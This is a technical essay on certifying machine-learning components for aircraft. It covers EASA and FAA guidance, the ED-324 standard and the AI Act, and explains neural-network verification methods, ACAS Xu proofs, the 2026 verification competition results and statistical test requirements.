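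Another objective, LM-13, covers robustness in adverse conditions, which for a camera could include raindrops on the lens, glare, a row of dead pixels or a half-built runway. EASA treats these conditions separately from stability because they can change the input greatly and may call for a different response. If an image is badly obscured, the constituent should report that it has no reliable position, whereas a stable network might give almost the same answer as before with high confidence.

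EASA acknowledged in Issue 02 that the technology might not yet be able to meet some of its objectives. It planned to complete its suggested methods using results from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a European research project on practical methods and tools. EASA lists the project's topics as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models, which are also the areas where applicants most need methods. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described a choice between proofs that cover everything and proofs that work on large networks.

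### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

The network that flies usually differs slightly from the one developers train. Training computers often store each weight as a 32-bit number, while an aircraft's computer may need 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Using 8-bit numbers would shrink a network with 50 million weights from 200 to 50 megabytes. That matters because, according to Christensen and colleagues, even the latest versions of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so almost every weight changes slightly. Developers may also remove weights that seem to have little effect.

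Each of these steps can change the network's answers, so the applicant has to identify the differences between the training and target computers and repeat the main checks on the converted model. The converted model might locate the runway correctly in 99 per cent of the test images, like the original, but fail on a different 1 per cent. If the new failures all came from approaches into a low sun, there would be a serious problem that the average did not show.

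Engineers then test the constituent with the camera, autopilot and other equipment. From this point the work resembles conventional verification, because they can compare the aircraft's path with the requirements. EASA also wants the system to record data in service so engineers can monitor its performance and investigate accidents.

### The objectives on attack

Three objectives in Issue 02 deal with security. The applicant identifies information-security risks to safety for the system and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning (IS-01), documents how it will reduce them (IS-02), and verifies that the protective measures work well enough (IS-03).

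For the runway network, IS-01 would cover poisoned training images, which conventional security standards largely leave out. The applicant might respond by recording the origin of every image, restricting access to the labels, and training a second network on another supplier's data to look for suspicious differences between the two. IS-03 would require evidence that these measures detect or stop an attack. For example, a team could secretly add poisoned images and see whether the reviewers found them.

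EASA leaves the principles of security assessment unchanged and adds guidance specific to AI. Its objectives therefore fit easily into the existing process, but it remains difficult to decide whether an attack would require enough effort. The objectives also do not set a value for δ, so an applicant could verify stability against changes of two brightness steps without establishing whether an attacker could make a change of three.

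### No learned components at Levels A and B

Issue 02 limits the DAL of machine-learning items, and this limit matters more for flight control than any single objective. For supervised learning, which uses training examples labeled with the right answers, EASA will at first accept only AI/ML constituents that contain no items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, it will accept only items at DAL D. EASA says this is because there is little experience with the guidance and some methods for meeting the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

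DAL A and B normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. A network that moves the control surfaces could push an airliner into a dive, so EASA would not accept it without some other protection. EASA would also exclude the runway network if an error in fog could cause a crash. The network might qualify as an aid that outlines the runway on a display in good weather, if an error could cause nothing worse than a major failure condition.

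An applicant could not avoid the limit just by adding a checker next to the network, because Issue 02 does not allow the usual reduction in assurance level for items inside an AI/ML constituent. The wording still seems to allow a lower level for the whole constituent if there is protection elsewhere in the aircraft. If an independent conventional system could detect a wrong runway position and break off the approach, engineers might show that the constituent needed only DAL C. They would need EASA's agreement before relying on this.

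Reinforcement learning faced a further obstacle because Issue 02 did not cover it. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 and opened it for comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Developers would have to justify the simulated scenarios and scoring formula used to train a controller by reinforcement, much as they justify the images and labels for the runway network.

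EASA may issue guidance on a technique without accepting it at every assurance level. Its announcement of Issue 03 lists the new techniques but does not mention ending the exclusion of DAL A and B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes one possible relaxation, a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA kept the exclusion, some functions could move from DAL B to C and become eligible, but a network whose error could crash an airliner would still be excluded.

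### The proposed European rules and the AI Act

EASA has also begun to turn the concept papers into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's stated rulemaking plan is based on Issue 02. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as technical guidance that follows the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

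The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies mostly indirectly to aircraft, which already have their own safety law, the Basic Regulation. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The article covers rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA wrote the NPA in response to Section 2, and hopes to extend the framework to other areas such as airports.

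Article 15 in Section 2, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. These include the main attacks on the runway network, but the Act gives no probability or level of attacker effort that a certification engineer could use as a target.

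EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, under the NPA, organisations would define an operational domain, show that their data represent it, and verify performance and robustness. They would then monitor measurable indicators in service for deviations. The proposal also covers unintended behaviour, performance that changes over time and inputs from outside the intended domain. It does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a network but must introduce the new version through a controlled change.

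EASA also told Halldale that the proposal would "initially" limit the criticality of AI systems. This suggests that EASA has kept the approach of Issue 02, though not necessarily its boundary between DAL B and C. The NPA is a general framework, and a second proposal has to connect it to the rules for particular areas such as large aeroplanes. Ryan reported in September 2026 that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

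### The industry standard

Both authorities expect to rely on ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, for much of the detail. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by members of the joint committee to an FAA meeting, describes how the draft fits between the standards for systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers would still use ARP4754B for the aircraft and its systems. For a learned component, they would use the new standard to cover its data, design, training and verification, then use DO-178C for the program that runs it and DO-254 for the chip.

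Like EASA, the committee draws a boundary around the learned part, which it calls a machine learning constituent. The constituent can contain several items, such as a program that prepares images and a dedicated chip that runs the network. It can also be part of one item, for example when the network is a single function in a larger program.

The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It defines safety through performance thresholds and acceptable errors, so a network known to misplace some runways still counts as correct if it stays within its agreed error limits. The whole argument then depends on whether those limits are safe, which is a question of validation.

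The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service, and only up to DAL C. If the hazard analysis requires a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. The committee excluded information security and human factors, and left reinforcement learning for the second issue. Even after publication, an applicant could use the standard for a runway display but not for a network that steers an airliner in fog, and would need other documents to address attacks on either. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, and a first SAE ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments.

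### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap consists mainly of principles and plans. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI that stays fixed in service. Those rules specify what equipment must achieve, not how engineers must build it. But the agency sees a need for new assurance methods below the level of the rules. It suggests extensive stress testing of the learned item, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

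The FAA doubts that one guideline could define the evidence for every use of AI. It wants to learn from individual projects, and suggests starting with functions whose failure condition is minor and using experimental aircraft and small drones to gain experience. For a small drone, DAL D might be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control, because a crash would endanger far fewer people. A company could therefore fly a learned controller on a drone years before anyone accepted it on an airliner. The experience would help engineers understand how such controllers fail, but it would not demonstrate the much lower failure rate required for an airliner.

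*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report issued in June, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses ways of verifying learned systems, including run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can take over from the AI. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and further research on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with AI. These recommendations go somewhat further than the roadmap, which stresses existing processes. The two are compatible if only the methods for meeting the rules change.

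| Question | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the guidance | Numbered objectives, followed by proposed rules | Principles, with methods agreed in each project |
| Where to start | Supervised learning no higher than DAL C, unsupervised learning at DAL D | Functions with low criticality, moving up with experience |
| Relationship between people and AI | Includes cooperation and "human-AI teaming" | Treats AI as a tool and avoids human-centred language |
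| Ethics | Part of every trustworthiness analysis | Outside the roadmap, except where bias affects safety |
| Learning in service | Not allowed in safety-related systems under the NPA | A research topic that may need new rules |

The difference in language matters in practice because a crew that thinks of the runway network as a colleague might expect it to notice its own mistakes or fail as a person would. The FAA says that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions", because it wants a person or company to remain responsible for every task. EASA also keeps the user accountable at Levels 1 and 2, so the authorities disagree less about responsibility than their wording suggests.

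The difference between EASA and the FAA over the form of guidance matters more to an applicant. EASA's approach lets a developer see early what evidence the authority is likely to want, but the developer may spend years on objectives that nobody has a good method for meeting. The FAA's approach lets a developer propose evidence that suits its product, but the agency admits that uncertainty about what it will accept is a barrier to bringing products to market.

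### Do the objectives ask for too little or too much?

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) report that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C in selected cases, such as a system that classifies runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level because no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every input.

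Their alternative, called a safety net, uses a network to compress the decision table of a collision-avoidance system, which for ACAS X takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, compare its answer with every entry and store the entries the network gets wrong in a small second table. In flight, the program checks the second table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. The combined system therefore gives the right answer for every entry in the original table, even if the network gets some wrong.

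In tests on two simplified versions of ACAS X, the best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. The safety net reduced the size of the horizontal system almost a thousandfold and that of the vertical system more than tenfold. But the researchers checked only the points in the tables, and aircraft can be anywhere between them. An earlier study used mathematical proof to cover the spaces between points, but for a much smaller set of encounters. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to ten thousand times larger than those in the experiment.

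The method works because the table gives the right answer for every listed situation. Nobody has such a table for runway images, so the method would not work for the runway network. It does reveal a weakness in EASA's limit, which depends on an item's assurance level and not on the strength of the evidence. Under Issue 02, EASA would exclude a safety net at DAL A or B even if engineers had checked every entry, but might accept a much less thoroughly checked network at DAL C. This is defensible as a temporary rule because the harm at DAL C is smaller, but EASA will eventually need a way to recognise stronger evidence.

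*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) objects instead that neither ED-324 nor the NPA contains a criterion for deciding whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. An applicant could meet every written requirement even though an important one was never written down. That is a real danger, but conventional aircraft face it too, as the 737 MAX showed. The paper also attributes the difficulty with neural networks to a lack of determinism, which is not quite right for a frozen network. Such a network can give the same output for the same image every time, and engineers still cannot trace that output to a requirement.

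The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, also wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use on board. If EASA applied this literally, it would rule out most deep neural networks at any assurance level. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to each user. A pilot might need to know only that the runway position is unreliable, while an accident investigator would need much more detail.

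Developers who try to follow the objectives have the opposite complaint. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA does not specify tools or processes for meeting them, even for a basic task like writing an ODD. They devised their own method and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, but it addresses only seven objectives, mostly from the early stages of the work, and they warn that it is not enough for a complete assurance case. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* calls the required evidence of completeness a "significant engineering hurdle" when the ODD has many dimensions.

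These complaints are more about missing methods than excessive caution, and they support EASA's decision to start at lower levels. If developers struggle to show that their data cover the ODD of a collision-avoidance system with a handful of numerical inputs, they are far from doing so for a camera with millions of pixels. The same objectives could still be too demanding for a simple cockpit aid. The FAA warns that undue burdens on less critical uses would prevent the industry from gaining the experience it needs for more critical ones.

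The European Union is also trying to make its AI rules easier to implement. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. EASA has therefore had to write its aviation requirements while lawmakers were reconsidering both laws, which connect those requirements to the AI Act.

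## Proving robustness mathematically

EASA's stability objective covers every slightly altered version of an image, and nobody can test them all. If each of a million pixels can become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker, the number of versions is five to the power of a million, which has almost 700,000 digits. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once because a frozen network is a very long formula. DO-333 already lets applicants use such proofs for conventional software.

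### Local robustness

A network is locally robust around an input x if its output stays acceptable for every nearby input:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e, then f(x′) is in S

This is close to EASA's stability condition. Here e is the largest input change considered, and a set S of safe outputs replaces the limit on how far the output may shift. Researchers often measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel. For the runway network, e might be two brightness steps, and S might contain every position within five metres of the true one.

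A program called a verifier tries to prove this statement or to find a counterexample, a permitted x′ whose output lies outside S. If the verifier runs out of time, the statement is neither proved nor disproved. The statement is local, so a proof about one photograph of a runway does not cover the one the camera takes a tenth of a second later.

### Four ways to bound an output

A network with two inputs is enough to show the main methods:

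y = 0.1 + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.1)

Each "max" is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common type of node that replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose both inputs are 0.5, an attacker can change each by up to 0.2, and the output is safe as long as y is not negative. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.6 and 1.4.

**Interval bounds** are the simplest method. The verifier works out the range of each node separately and passes it on. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, so the lowest value the verifier can rule in is:

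y ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.2

This calculation fails to prove safety, although the network is safe. It combines the lowest output of the first unit with the highest output of the second, which cannot occur together because both depend on the same sum. In a deep network, this kind of error makes the bounds looser with each layer.

**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the shared inputs. The verifier encloses each unit between two straight lines, then combines the lines into one formula in x₁ and x₂. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a unit whose total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

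αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

The verifier may choose any α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for the second unit is 0.375(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6). Choosing α = 0 for the first unit again gives a lower bound of −0.2. Choosing α = 0.375 cancels the terms in x₁ + x₂ and gives y ≥ −0.05, which is much closer to the true minimum but still not a proof.

The CROWN family of verifiers works this way, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. One pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN, the best-known member, refers to the search for good values of α.

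**Case splitting** removes the remaining slack. Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its total. Two units give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.6 to 1 | 0.1 |
| on | off | 1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| on | on | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.2 |
| off | on | impossible | none |

The output is therefore at least 0.1, and the network is safe. Combining the two methods reduces the verifier's work to two cases. If it splits only the first unit, the second is also off in one half. In the other half, linear relaxation gives y ≥ 0.1 + 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is never below 0.1.

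This combination is called branch and bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample with an ordinary gradient attack, then calculates bounds, and splits only where the bounds are inconclusive. It can split the range of an input as well as the state of a unit. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

**Exact solvers** turn the network and the property into equations and inequalities, then search for a solution that breaks the property. One kind, mixed-integer programming, gives each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks whose nodes use curves learned in training. The method replaces each curve with straight pieces and a bounded error, and has been tried on networks of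 20 to 22,000 parameters. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses quadratic limits instead of straight lines, which can give tighter bounds but take more computation.

### Why the number of cases can explode

A verifier needs to consider only one case for a unit that stays on, or stays off, for every permitted input. Any other unit is undecided and can double the number of cases, so n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases, or about a million for 20 units and 10¹⁵ for 50. Fewer units are undecided when the permitted input change, e, is small, so a verifier may handle a huge network with a tiny e but fail on a small network with a large e.

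*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. A formula with v variables and c conditions translates into a network with only v inputs and c + 2v hidden units. Until recently, many computer scientists assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implied that verifiers must also take exponential time on the hardest networks.

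In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These results remove one common argument for an exponential running time. The problem is still NP-complete, and a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be far too long. The results also don't automatically give a faster verifier, because translating a real network's arithmetic into 3-SAT can multiply the number of variables many times.

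It is too early to see a practical effect in the field's annual competition, because teams submitted their verifiers by mid-July, before the refutation. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds each. For networks of practical interest, loose bounds seem to be a bigger obstacle than the theoretical worst case.

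### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the early progress came from work on ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a large table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

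The table has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values), determine which of 45 networks is used. Each network takes the other five inputs, the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: no turn, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters.

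Earlier verifiers had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues handled networks with 300 by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Their program, Reluplex, at first allows a ReLU unit's output to differ from what its total requires. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into cases only when the fixes are not enough, and many units never need splitting.

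They proved several kinds of property:

- A network always reports that there is no conflict if the intruder is far enough away.
- It never reports this if the intruder is close and on a collision course.
- Small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advice.

Another of the ten properties requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 queries. In the original work, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish.

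By 2026 three verifiers could settle all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Alpha-beta-CROWN often needed about two seconds per query. The verifiers proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, so in about a quarter of the queries the network does not have the property being checked. A counterexample shows that a network breaks a written rule, but not whether an aircraft would be harmed.

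### How the compressed system proved unsafe

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network orders a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating. Every order satisfies the rule requiring a turn, yet the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder.

To rule this out, a proof has to include the aircraft's movement and the network's later decisions. Bak and Tran did this for the 45 networks, assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each instruction immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these generous assumptions is unlikely to be safe in real traffic.

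The researchers worked backwards from all the dangerous situations, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet (150 metres) apart. They divided these situations into small groups and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to see whether the networks would have given the advice that led from there to the danger. If so, they went back another second. If no earlier situation remained, that group was unreachable. If they could trace a group back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where an encounter begins, they had found a way for the system to fail.

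Rounding positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks kept the number of situations finite. The verifier only had to run each network on a list of inputs, so the network's internal structure didn't matter. The method works for networks with five inputs but would be infeasible for one that takes in a million pixels.

Rounding changes the system, so a failure might come from the rounding alone. Bak and Tran therefore made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. They could prove the rounded system safe only after restricting the speed of the aircraft it controls.

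This result concerns an early research prototype, so it is not evidence against equipment built to the later standard. But it is strong evidence that single-output proofs can miss serious failures. Researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks, and those proofs did not reveal that the system could fail at its only task. The runway network could have the same problem. A proof that it locates the runway correctly in one image does not show that the autopilot, using hundreds of these position estimates in a row, will bring the aircraft to the touchdown point.

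### Following a controller through time

Reachability analysis usually runs forwards. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within 20 metres of the glide path at a given distance. It calculates a set that certainly contains every state one step later, then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets includes a dangerous state, the aircraft is safe for the number of steps calculated.

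Each set is slightly too large, and the error can compound because the next step starts from that set. A system that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in the last minute of an approach. If each step made the set 2 per cent too wide and nothing shrank it, the final set would be more than 100,000 times too wide. A controller that steers back towards the glide path shrinks the set, but the verifier can prove this only if its bounds are tight enough.

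Certificates avoid following every step. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller must reduce it at every step:

V(next state) − V(state) ≤ −κV(state)

If this holds for some positive κ at every state in a region that the system cannot leave, the system will approach the target from anywhere in that region. A barrier function h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. If h can never fall below zero when the system starts in a safe state, the system stays safe indefinitely, whether or not it reaches the target.

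A simplified landing shows how both work. Let d be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and suppose that each second the autopilot removes a tenth of the distance that it measures. If the runway network's error is w, then:

next d = d − 0.1(d + w) = 0.9d − 0.1w

With no error, V = d² works as a Lyapunov function because it falls by 19 per cent a second. With an error of up to five metres, h = 5 − |d| works as a barrier certificate. An aircraft within five metres of the centreline moves to at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 metres from it, so it never leaves that band. The certificate is valid only while the error w stays within the five-metre limit. If an attacker keeps the error at thirty metres, an aircraft that starts on the centreline is almost 29 metres off after half a minute.

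A real aircraft has inertia and meets gusts, so its certificate would be far more complicated. Engineers often train V or h as another neural network, then use a verifier to prove the required inequality for every state in a box. The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how to write these conditions in a form that alpha-beta-CROWN accepts, including a version that allows for limited disturbances such as wind.

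The 2026 competition included 80 Lyapunov queries for a small flying robot with six state variables. Two verifiers settled all of them, proving 68 and refuting 12. These queries model the robot's motion with a small network trained to imitate its physics, so the proofs apply to that imitation. Another set covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 queries, and half of the certificates were wrong.

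### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition had eight teams and 25 sets of queries in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it grew to eleven teams and 30 sets, with 3,618 queries in all. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives the best verifier's results on nine of the sets.

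| Task | Parameters per network | Input numbers | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a flying robot | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
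| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 h | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The organisers left out many queries that a simple method can prove, so the numbers of open queries are not a failure rate for ordinary images. Even so, the results for VGG16 show that size alone no longer rules out a proof. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) still puts the limit for formal methods at a few thousand neurons, which is out of date for narrow queries like these. The Collins network has about as many inputs as the runway network would. Verifiers refuted all six of its queries, but a refutation takes only one bad input, so the competition did not show that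 they can prove anything at that scale.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of networks, which classified images of 32 by 32 pixels, was trained to make proofs easier. The best compromise classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent stayed correct under any change of two brightness steps. For changes of eight steps, the figures for the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 attempts. A landing system that was provably right about two images in three would be useless. Runway photographs also have about a thousand times as many pixels as the images in these tests.

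The taxiing example is the closest to the runway network. Its controller uses a camera image to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers made the problem manageable by joining the controller to a second network that generates the image. The combined network takes only four numbers as input: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Verifiers could then check that the steering stayed close to a simple formula over whole ranges of positions. Nine verifiers settled all 60 queries. The proofs cover every image that the second network can generate, but a real camera may capture others.

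Another set deals directly with camera movement and shows how small the proven regions can be. A typical query allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. An airliner on final approach travels nearly seven metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. Engineers would need hundreds of thousands of such proofs to cover that distance for one runway in one set of lighting conditions.

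Speed is less of a problem than these limits suggest. The whole competition allows each verifier about 148 hours of computing, and an engineer who retrains a network or converts it to 8-bit numbers can run the same queries again. Verifiers have also become faster to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

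A proof is unreliable if the program that produced it has an error. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer in the main track or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One new entry did so 955 times because of a late programming mistake. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Alpha-beta-CROWN did so once, and Vibecheck had no recorded errors.

A verifier's errors can also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about one type of image network, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The organisers can identify a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and few are known for these queries. ACT may use a better method, or some of its 77 additional proofs may be wrong.

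Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every result, so a network could cross a safety limit that it was proved never to reach. The verifier PyRAT can account for this rounding on ordinary processors. A proof for an aircraft would have to match the flight computer's arithmetic and the network's final weights.

An applicant who wanted to replace tests with such proofs would have to qualify the verifier as a tool, which would be hard for large research software that changes every year. It might be better for the verifier to write out each proof in steps that a small separate program can check, because engineers would then need to qualify only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

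### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, but its guarantees are probabilistic. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. For an output such as a runway position, it can take the median instead. A small change to the original image barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it can barely alter how often the network gives each answer.

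The guarantee for a vote has a simple formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than r can alter the result:

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and r is the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. This guarantee covers deliberate changes as well as accidental ones, unlike black-box statistical certification, which estimates how often random changes cause errors.

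The result is probabilistic because nobody knows p exactly. Suppose σ is 64 brightness steps, which is heavy noise, and the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 copies. An engineer can then conclude, with one chance in a thousand of being wrong, that p is at least 0.9993, which makes r about 205. Reducing the chance of error to one in a billion only lowers r to about 184.

The bigger problem is that r is small compared with real attacks. Changing each of a million pixels by two steps gives a distance of 2,000, about ten times r. A printed pattern that changes 300 pixels by 100 steps each gives about 1,700. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so at ten images a second, 10,000 copies would require 100,000 runs a second on an aircraft's computer. With 100 copies, r would be at most about 96 for the same one-in-a-thousand risk.

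### Writing down what has to be proved

Every method in this section needs an exact description of the permitted inputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write one in terms of distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, they can describe some simple changes. Uniform haze, for instance, roughly mixes the image x with a grey level g:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tg

A verifier could try to prove that the runway position stays within five metres for every t from 0 to 0.5. There is no such formula for rain, because drops on the lens bend the light, drops in the air blur it, and a wet runway reflects the sky and the approach lights. These effects depend on the wind, the wipers, the time of day and the tarmac.

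Engineers could get round this by training a network to generate images of rain, then proving that the runway network is safe for every image the first network can produce. The competition has a simple version, in which one network slants handwritten digits and the verifier checks that a second network still reads them correctly. Six verifiers settled all 72 queries. For rain, engineers would still have to show that the generated images include everything a pilot might meet, and they have no exact description of real rain to compare them with.

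In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network, much like the one in the running example, to find the corners and markings of a runway. They note that formal methods "often require strong assumptions" and scale poorly to complex problems, and they check the network's answers in flight instead.

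Physical attacks are even harder to describe. Engineers could define one attack as any choice of colours on a flat sheet two metres square beside the runway. At a distance of 100 metres, the sheet would cover about 300 pixels, which a verifier might manage for a single image. A full proof would also have to cover every position of the sheet, every distance and every kind of light. Even that proof would leave out a larger sheet, a mirror, a projector, smoke and a laser aimed at the lens. Engineers could add each of these to the description, but an attacker could use something they had not thought of.

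## What testing can show, and how many hours it takes

Testing can cover conditions that nobody can write a formula for, such as rain on a camera lens, because engineers can fly an aircraft through real rain and observe the result. It can also produce a failure rate, which neither the software standards nor a proof about one image provides, but this takes many hours of testing.

### Failure-free hours

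Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that a test of T hours passes without one is:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

Engineers want the test to be long enough that a system worse than the limit would probably fail during it. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of passing a system exactly at the limit, they set the formula to 0.05 and solve for T:

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

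Statisticians then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ. The table applies the formula to the limits for each class of failure condition, assuming each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 1 year | 9 hours |
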